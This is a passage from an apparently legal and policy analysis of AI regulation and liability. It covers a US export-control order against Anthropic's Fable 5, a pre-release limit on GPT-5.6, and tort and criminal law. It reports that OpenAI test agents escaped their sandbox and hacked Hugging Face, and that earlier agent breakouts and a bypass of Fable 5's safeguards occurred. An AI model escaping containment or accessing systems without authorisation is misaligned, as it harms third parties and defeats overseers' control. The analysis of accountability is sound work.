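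Neither fits the order neatly. A German using Fable 5 to write a spreadsheet formula has no obvious connection to Russian military intelligence. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the facts behind his finding of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether he had followed section 4817's procedure for consulting other agencies and notifying the public before controlling a new technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026).

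Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He said that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from other departments (S&P Global (2026)). His answer doesn't settle the matter, because the members had asked about the procedure for first bringing a technology under control.

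### Is using a model over the internet an export?

When someone in Berlin types a question into Fable 5, they receive an answer, but the model stays on a server. Whether the order was lawful as applied to ordinary users depends largely on whether Anthropic "exports" anything in that exchange.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal framework "facially plausible" and distinguished three things the government might be controlling. The model weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. Under the *deemed export* rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so a control on weights could apply to Anthropic's foreign engineers. It would not affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights.

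Some of the model's answers might also be subject to export controls. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and those items include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer explaining how to build such a tool might therefore count as technology, and sending it to a foreigner might count as an export.

Access to the running model is the hardest case for the government. US export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the House thought existing law did not already cover such use. A government lawyer could answer that legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

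Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* presents the fullest case against the order. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. A Fable 5 user does not see the model's weights, source code or design, so on this argument Anthropic releases nothing to that user.

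The government would likely reply by pointing to *distillation*, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model that copies some of its abilities. The department could argue that access amounts to release if enough of it lets a foreign company reproduce the technology. Anthropic itself has accused foreign AI companies, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities in this way. The essay responds with a comparison to object code, which the deemed export rule leaves out even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to source code.

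Distillation also takes so many questions that concern about it justifies a limit on bulk use better than a ban on a single question from any foreigner. The department would probably do better to combine the distillation argument with the one about dangerous answers. It could say that nobody knows in advance which request will get past the safeguards, and that people in friendly countries can pass answers on to hostile intelligence services. A licence requirement for all foreigners would then be a precaution against both risks. The essay's objection is that Lutnick's letter restricted the models without identifying any controlled item that their answers might help build.

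By these arguments, the case for the order was strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights and weakest for members of the public. Yet Anthropic had to shut the models down for everyone because of the public's access.

### A lawsuit that ended without an answer

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, the US legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to annul the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against its enforcement. Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform, and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the export control statute (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)).

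Legion faced a harder task than the drilling companies in *Hornbeck*. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the general statute on judicial review, the source of the "arbitrary and capricious" test. A challenger therefore has to argue mainly that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, as Spencer Fane reported in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether remote use is an export, so the department can make the same claim again.

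### Two accounts of the danger

Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how much this mattered and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's version. He said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. He also said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Kessler later denied that a phone call had prompted the order and told the committee that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, did that evaluation.

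Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the bypass as narrow and the software flaws the model had found as minor and already known. At that point the government had given the company only verbal evidence. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

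Even with a real bypass, the order would have been pointless if attackers could get the same help from models that stayed online. The best public evidence on this is Anthropic's own comparison, which is not independent. The company also reports that CAISI's researchers found its old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order. The administration could reply that strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, and that it had to act before it knew how wide the gap was.

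Politics complicates both accounts. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. This raises the suspicion that the order was a punishment but doesn't prove it. Published criteria would have made the suspicion easier to test.

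### The request to OpenAI

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked a US company to restrict an AI model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to around 20 partners, with the government approving each customer (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the government had lifted the limits that month, after CAISI tested the model.

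Like OpenAI's later pauses, this was not a legal restriction. An executive order of 2 June had let developers voluntarily show models to the government up to 30 days before release, and it expressly stated that it did not create compulsory licensing. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own decision as voluntary but did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI nevertheless had reason to think that refusing would hurt it. Unnamed sources cited by Tom's Hardware said Lutnick telephoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against releasing the model without approval. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. A request like the one to OpenAI can achieve much of what an order would, but a company that complies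 has no decision to challenge in court, and the government never has to show that it had the power to require compliance.

The request also covered only who outside OpenAI could use GPT-5.6, not OpenAI's own experiments. Days after the limits ended, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face break-in during an internal test.

### No victim, no finding of fault

Lutnick could impose the licence requirement without showing that Fable 5 had hurt anyone, or that Anthropic had been careless or broken a rule. A negligence claim would have needed both an injured party and proof of carelessness. Anthropic stated on 12 June that it knew of no bypass that had led to a harmful result, and the government's public case was about what attackers might do. Sacks accused the company of putting its product ahead of safety, but the licence requirement did not depend on that being true.

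Nobody received damages under the order, and customers such as Legion lost a service without any finding against them.

Whether the order was lawful depended on the power the department had used. If remote use is not an export, the order was unlawful for most users, however dangerous the model was. If it is, US courts might have upheld the order even if the department had overestimated the danger, because they usually defer to the executive's predictions about national security.

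### Amodei's proposal for a power to block models

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop its models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration. Developers whose training runs exceed a certain amount of computing power would have to submit their models for testing by a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. If the assessment pointed to unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter" deployment. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to reverse past releases.

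He attached the condition that the power should cover only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted the law to protect developers against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A companion document, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would apply the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Developers that broke the rules would face civil penalties tied to their worldwide revenue.

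Such a law would have covered Fable 5, since the government was worried about cyberattacks. But Lutnick would have needed an outside assessment, and Anthropic could have argued about its findings instead of guessing at them from a letter without details.

Some of the dispute would have remained, because assessors would still have had to decide whether a risk is unacceptable when weaker models offer attackers the same help. Legislators would have to say whether the government may act before the assessment is ready. The size thresholds spare small developers the cost of testing, but they would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. A power over deployment, like the EU's power to withdraw a model, would not by itself have let the government stop OpenAI's ExploitGym runs.

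## Civil liability: compensation for harm already done

Unlike the order against Fable 5, a claim for damages needs an injured party, and that party decides whether to sue.

In the AI Frontiers commentary *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier gives tort law three purposes: to compensate injured people, to deter excessive risks and to right wrongs by holding the responsible party to account. A settlement can compensate the injured person and provide some deterrence, but the developer usually pays without admitting fault, so nobody establishes who was responsible.

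Even if a court ordered OpenAI to pay Hugging Face $10 million, OpenAI could lawfully repeat the same test the next day. It would be taking a large financial risk, because it could hardly argue in a second case that the danger was unforeseeable. But Hugging Face would need an injunction to stop it.

### What a negligence claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. The claimant loses if any of them is missing. Each US state has its own version of these rules, though the basic elements are similar.

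**Duty.** In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. A developer owes this duty to anyone its work foreseeably endangers, including people who have never used its models.

The duty is harder to establish when a user deliberately caused the harm. Courts tend not to hold a defendant liable for someone else's misuse that it could not have foreseen. Frontier developers publicly warn that criminals may misuse their models, which makes that defence difficult. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. A similar dispute continues over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.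 The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT failed to detect the threat in the accused gunman's conversations, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In November 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss claims by survivors and victims' families, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

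**Breach.** A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed this as B < PL. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the loss (L). If the precaution only makes the accident less likely, P is the reduction in probability. In the earlier example, isolating the test machines cost $1 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $50 million loss from 5% to 1%. The expected saving is 0.04 × $50 million = $2 million a year, more than the $1 million cost, so a developer that left out the isolation would be negligent.

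Courts rarely have such figures for AI. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) thinks judges will ask whether a developer used well-established safety techniques, but are unlikely to ask whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it. Similarly, after a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the journey was worth the risk.

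Claimants look for a precaution that the developer already knew how to take. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days. They argue that under OpenAI's published rules for its models, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less weight (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). A jury may find this persuasive because the argument doesn't depend on OpenAI inventing a new safety technique. OpenAI could answer that recognising copied text is much easier than telling dangerous medical advice from useful information.

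**Causation.** The claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that it was a foreseeable result. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used an AI model, let alone which one. Even with the full record of a conversation between a model and a person in despair, it can be hard to show that a different answer would have changed what the person did next.

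A claimant does not always need to explain why a model produced a particular answer, which may be impossible. If a filter would have blocked the answer whatever its cause, the claimant can rely on the missing filter. The lack of an explanation matters more when the alleged mistake is in training, because the claimant must then show that different training would have produced a different answer. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes that courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable type of harm, and leave it to the company to prove that it took adequate care and had no reasonable safer design.

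The developer is often one of several companies behind an AI service. One may supply data, another train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth sell the finished service. Each can blame the others, and a company that removed the developer's safeguards may well bear most of the responsibility. Courts can divide liability according to fault. They can also impose *joint and several liability*, which lets the victim collect the full amount from any one of the companies and leaves the companies to settle their shares among themselves.

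California's AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that an AI caused the harm on its own. The defendant can still dispute foreseeability and causation, or argue that someone else was at fault.

**Damage.** Negligence law readily covers bodily injury and physical damage to property, but it often doesn't cover *purely economic loss*, meaning lost money without injury or property damage. Suppose an AI agent disables a payment service for a day and 10,000 shops lose sales. In many states, the shops could not recover their losses in negligence, because courts fear unlimited liability to an unlimited number of people. There are exceptions, such as when the parties have a special relationship. Since AI models mostly act through text and software, this rule may prevent people from recovering for much of the financial harm they cause.

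### Defective products and abnormally dangerous activities

Product liability focuses on the condition of a product. US law recognises three kinds of defect. A *manufacturing defect* makes one item differ from its intended design, a *design defect* makes the whole product line unreasonably dangerous, and a *warning defect* leaves users without information they need. The manufacturing category hardly fits a model whose copies are all identical. For a design defect, many courts require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, so liability that is called strict can end up close to negligence.

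Whether a model is legally a product remains open. Van der Merwe and colleagues reported in 2024 that courts most often did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. Lawyers have since had more success by separating a service's design from the words it displays. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case about social media, the judge held that Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for other people's content, did not cover design choices such as beauty filters. Hilbert reports that a jury then found against Meta and Google. This separation is harder to make for a chatbot, because it is designed to produce words.

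Liability for *abnormally dangerous activities* goes further, because the defendant pays even after taking every reasonable precaution. Storing explosives in a town is the usual example. Courts consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how valuable it is to society. They are reluctant to add new activities to this category, and they generally do not apply this liability to dangerous objects that have left the defendant's control.

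OpenAI's test agents had not left its control in that sense, because they were still running on its machines when they attacked Hugging Face. Few companies run hundreds of agents with strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards, which also favours the claimant. But better isolation would probably have contained the agents, and a court is less likely to impose strict liability when ordinary care can remove most of the danger.

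Weil helped draft a Rhode Island bill for cases in which nobody was provably careless. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable business, and it steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The user could not have foreseen this, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented it. The bill would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort when done by a human and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it. Some torts require a state of mind, such as intent. The court would presume that the agent had that state of mind if it would infer it in a human who acted the same way, and the developer could try to rebut the presumption.

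### Who could claim for the Hugging Face break-in?

| Possible claimant | Likely loss | Possible claims | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Rebuilding machines, replacing credentials, forensic work and staff time | Computer-access statutes, negligence, perhaps breach of contract | Proving that OpenAI acted knowingly; limits on economic loss |
| The Modal customer whose application the agents took over | Repairs and interrupted service | Computer-access statutes, negligence | The loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit |
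| The company whose account the agents used to store files | Investigation and clean-up | Computer-access statutes, negligence | Probably a small loss |
| Users whose credentials the agents found | Time spent securing their accounts | Negligence | Little measurable damage; the credentials were already public |

Hugging Face has the strongest case, and the evidence that OpenAI breached its duty is unusually good. OpenAI had seen agents get online without permission, left its usual safeguards off and resumed cyber tests a day before the agents escaped again. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI can reply that it had to turn safeguards off to measure what the models could do, but that does not explain why the test machines could reach the internet.

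OpenAI considers the break-in as much a failure of alignment as of security. Security is the better ground for a claimant, because engineers have long known how to isolate a machine, while there is no settled standard for training an agent not to try to leave its sandbox. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had described a hypothetical case in which a model wrote a computer worm during a capability test and the worm escaped through a flaw in the developer's containment. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law.

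Causation is also easier to prove than in most AI cases, because both companies have detailed logs. OpenAI could argue that the blame is shared by the users who exposed their credentials and by Hugging Face, whose software had flaws. That argument would more likely reduce the damages than defeat the claim.

A negligence claim would be weakest on damage, because the agents broke no hardware. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that compromised servers count as damaged property, or that an exception to the economic loss rule applies. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act avoids this problem by letting victims of unauthorised access sue for the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing their systems if losses reach $5,000 within a year. California's computer-access law gives a similar right.

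But these statutes require intentional or knowing access. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs, but an AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, so its "knowledge" doesn't automatically become the company's. No published evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew of the attack before 20 July. Hugging Face would have to argue that OpenAI staff who had seen agents break out and let the tests continue were wilfully blind to where the agents might go next.

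Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power as compensation, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. The company could still sue, since the federal statute allows two years to do so.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST seeks no damages and is asking a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which does not let private claimants recover damages.

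LASST, the group suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, was not itself a victim of the hack. It says the incident forced it to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), the group alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". A ruling on what OpenAI knew could help Hugging Face in a later claim, but Hugging Face cannot recover its repair costs through LASST's case.

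### What courts have decided in chatbot cases

Most private claims against AI companies so far concern what chatbots told people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot service, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed an intense attachment to one of the chatbots. Her claims included negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices.

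In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the Character.AI app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. According to Hilbert, she was not yet willing to classify the chatbot's output as speech. The companies could therefore still raise the First Amendment again. Google stayed in the case because Garcia alleged that it knew the risks when it contributed the underlying technology.

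At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the chatbot caused Sewell's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, and no jury considered causation. Conway's ruling does not bind other courts, but lawyers can cite it to argue that a chatbot is a product.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar questions about a general-purpose model. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Like Wan's parents, they point out that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denies liability and attributes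 any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

In January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI. The total was 13 according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) and 12 according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle shared evidence and legal questions. Murphy's procedural order put the cases on hold until they had a trial judge. It did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its design was defective or whether it caused any of the deaths.

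Claimants in several of the cases argue *negligence per se*, a theory under which breaking a safety statute can itself establish carelessness. Of the eight suits that lawyers described in their request for coordination, four relied on this theory, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

A ruling for the Raines would not settle every other case. Federal judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to let a suit over a murder-suicide wait for the coordinated proceedings. According to Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and harm to others. Evidence that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could encourage suicide would therefore not prove that the company foresaw a killing.

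OpenAI has won one of the few AI cases to reach judgment. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him. It found that the journalist had not believed the answer, that Walters had not proved that OpenAI was careless, and that he had suffered no damage. The result might have been different if an employer had believed the answer and fired him.

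*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports five private complaints against the company in one October week, alongside eight by state attorneys general.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into their own law by 9 December 2026, replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products remain under the old rules, but a substantial modification can bring them under the new ones. For example, if a developer substantially changes an existing chatbot through an update in 2027, the changed version can count as newly placed on the market.

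The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a customer's device or on a remote server. It exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

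Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes.

Hugging Face could not have used the directive even if the break-in had happened in 2027, because it is a company, its data was for professional use, and OpenAI had never put the main research model on the market. The directive would fit a family's claim in a case like *Raine* much better, because it covers both death and psychological injury.

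An AI developer sued by such a family could still argue that its chatbot's advice is information, which the directive's recitals say is not a product. It could cite *VI v Krone-Verlag*, a 2021 case in which the EU's Court of Justice held that bad health advice in a column did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The family could answer that the newspaper only printed a columnist's text, whereas the chatbot's software produced the advice, so the defect is in the software.

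The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. According to the legal publisher Chambers, courts must also presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use or breaches certain mandatory safety rules. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

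Developers can still escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. It could matter a great deal for unexplained model behaviour. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. Published research on a type of failure would make the defence much harder to use.

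### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved certain kinds of fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year.

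The withdrawal matters most to claimants whom the Product Liability Directive does not cover, such as a company with a hacked server, a person who has lost only money, or a job applicant rejected by a biased system. They have to rely on national tort law or on other statutes, such as anti-discrimination laws, so the rules on proof can differ between France and Germany, for example, even if the same model caused the same loss in both.

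### Federal liability bills in the United States

Congress has not passed a general law on civil liability for AI. The bill closest to the EU's approach is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products, settling a question that Conway answered only for one app. It would also create a federal right to sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express promise about the product. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law.

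Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems at work, provided the developers publish certain technical information. Neither bill has passed, and both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Until Congress acts, most claimants have to rely on state law.

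### The argument over relying on liability

Weil's main argument is that liability works even though people disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is. Before a legislature imposes an expensive safety rule, enough of its members have to agree that the risk justifies the cost. A court only needs to establish what happened to the plaintiff. A developer also pays more when it causes more harm, so a company with a harmless product would have little to fear.

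Liability also helps people who are not the developer's customers. A ChatGPT customer who dislikes its answers can switch to a competitor, but Hugging Face could not protect itself from OpenAI's agents that way. Having to pay for such harm gives developers a reason to use what they know about their own systems to prevent it. Weil prefers strict liability because it gives them that reason even where courts have no settled standard of care.

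Disagreement about risk still affects what developers do before an accident. Suppose the real yearly chance of a $50 million loss is 5%, but a developer's managers believe it is 0.1%. They expect to pay $50,000 a year on average and see no reason to spend $1 million on isolation. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that under a liability system, the companies that push ahead fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger. Damages also cannot fully deter a company from risking a loss larger than it could pay.

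Delay is a more practical objection. Tort cases can take years or decades, and most viable claims settle before judgment. Wan's parents sued in October 2026 over GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had removed from its consumer app in February, the day after she died. Hilbert applies OpenAI's estimates to its traffic and calculates that more than two million ChatGPT messages a week may indicate psychosis or mania. A judgment in 2029 would come too late to help most of the people who wrote those messages.

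The threat of a judgment can push a company to make its product safer before a court rules. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. The timing does not prove that the lawsuit prompted the list, but a company facing many similar claims has a clear motive to fix the problem before the first trial.

Frazier objects that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in ways they don't intend. Courts can hear expert witnesses, though many leading researchers work for the developers or have close ties to them. Weil replies that governments lack expertise too, and that strict liability spares judges from deciding how much care was enough. Judges would still have to decide difficult questions of causation.

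A negligence system can also discourage developers from looking for danger, because a claimant can later use a company's internal report of a risk to show that the company knew about it. OpenAI's records of its agents' earlier escapes would be among the best evidence against it, and a less thorough company would have fewer such records. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document risks, or treating it as evidence of care when they do.

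Some harms have no suitable claimant. If a model floods an election with false stories, no individual voter can easily prove a personal loss. If a model costs ten million people $2 each, the total loss is $20 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $2. A class action, in which one case covers many people with similar claims, can help when individual losses are too small to sue over, but it does little when personal losses are hard to prove.

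National borders add a further obstacle. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but did not go through with it. Even with an obvious injury and a known defendant, a claimant in that position must find out which country's courts can hear the case and which country's law applies.

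## Criminal liability and administrative fines

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, but a prosecutor would not need its permission to bring charges. The state brings criminal cases mainly to punish. Damages depend on the victim's loss, and the length of a halt should depend on the remaining danger, but the severity of a punishment depends mainly on how serious the wrong was. A court can therefore punish a developer even for a fault that the developer has since repaired.

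### Prices and sanctions

In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal economist Robert Cooter distinguished a *price*, which is money owed for doing what the law permits, from a *sanction*, which is a burden the law imposes for doing what it forbids. Strict liability works like a price because a developer that pays for every break-in its agents cause may decide that its tests are worth the cost. With a sanction, the law forbids that choice, however much the developer would gain from it.

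Prices and sanctions also affect behaviour differently. As a developer isolates its test machines better, the amount it expects to pay falls gradually under a price but drops sharply under a sanction once the isolation is good enough to be lawful. Cooter concluded that people facing a sanction respond strongly to changes in the legal standard and only weakly to small changes in the penalty, whereas people facing a price adjust to every change in it.

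He recommended prices where officials can measure the harm but don't know how much care is right, and sanctions where they know what conduct to require but can't measure the harm. The cost of cleaning up a server is easy to measure, which favours damages. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from helping a stranger build a biological weapon, so a prohibition backed by a sanction suits that danger better. A price should depend only on the harm, but a sanction should rise if the offender acted deliberately or has done the same thing before, since a lower one has evidently failed to deter.

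### What a prosecutor must prove

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that most crimes require both a prohibited act or omission and a guilty state of mind. Statutes differ in the state of mind they require, which could matter if an engineer left a test machine connected to the internet and an agent used the connection to enter another company's server.

| State of mind | What it would mean for the engineer |
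|---|---|
| Intention | She left the connection open so that the agent would enter the server |
| Knowledge | She was practically certain that it would |
| Recklessness | She saw a serious risk that it would and ignored it without good reason |
| Negligence | She did not see the risk, but a careful engineer would have |

Criminal statutes seldom make negligence enough for a serious offence.

To convict the company, a prosecutor must also attribute the offence to it. Under US federal law, a company is guilty if any employee, however junior, commits the offence within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English law has traditionally required a guilty mind in someone who directs the company, though a 2023 act also lets courts attribute senior managers' economic crimes to it.

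In a large company, knowledge may be spread among many employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew. One team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in May, and other staff had handled the alarm in June, so a prosecutor could combine their knowledge to show that the company was aware of a danger. This method does not work for intention, so it could not show that the company meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers if no employee meant them to.

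A third route is to prosecute an individual officer. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a US supermarket chain, when inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. He knew of the problem and had left it to subordinates. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction under the federal food and drug act because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. The prosecutor did not have to prove that Park intended the violation, but an officer who was powerless to prevent one has a defence. This *responsible-officer doctrine* applies to minor offences under certain public-health and safety statutes, so it does not make a chief executive guilty of every crime the company commits.

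### Did OpenAI "intentionally" access Hugging Face's computers?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which Hugging Face could sue, also creates criminal offences. One covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby recklessly causes damage. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) considers a prosecution plausible. It argues that OpenAI may have recklessly disregarded a known risk when it gave highly capable models the task of exploiting software flaws, switched off safeguards and left a route to the internet.

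This argument covers only the damage element of the offence, for which recklessness is enough. The access must still be intentional, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

Schneier compared the break-in to the Morris worm, which he described as another experiment that escaped the lab. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It spread far faster than he had planned and disabled thousands of machines. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not the damage. The ruling helps the prosecution because it would not have to prove that OpenAI intended any damage. It would still have to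 prove intended access, which is harder than it was against Morris. He wrote and released his program to get into other people's computers, while OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay in their sandboxes.

Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case in which a remote software update caused unintended damage to a car. The court found that the owner had adequately alleged intent. However, Porsche had chosen to send the update to the car, whereas OpenAI did not choose Hugging Face as a target.

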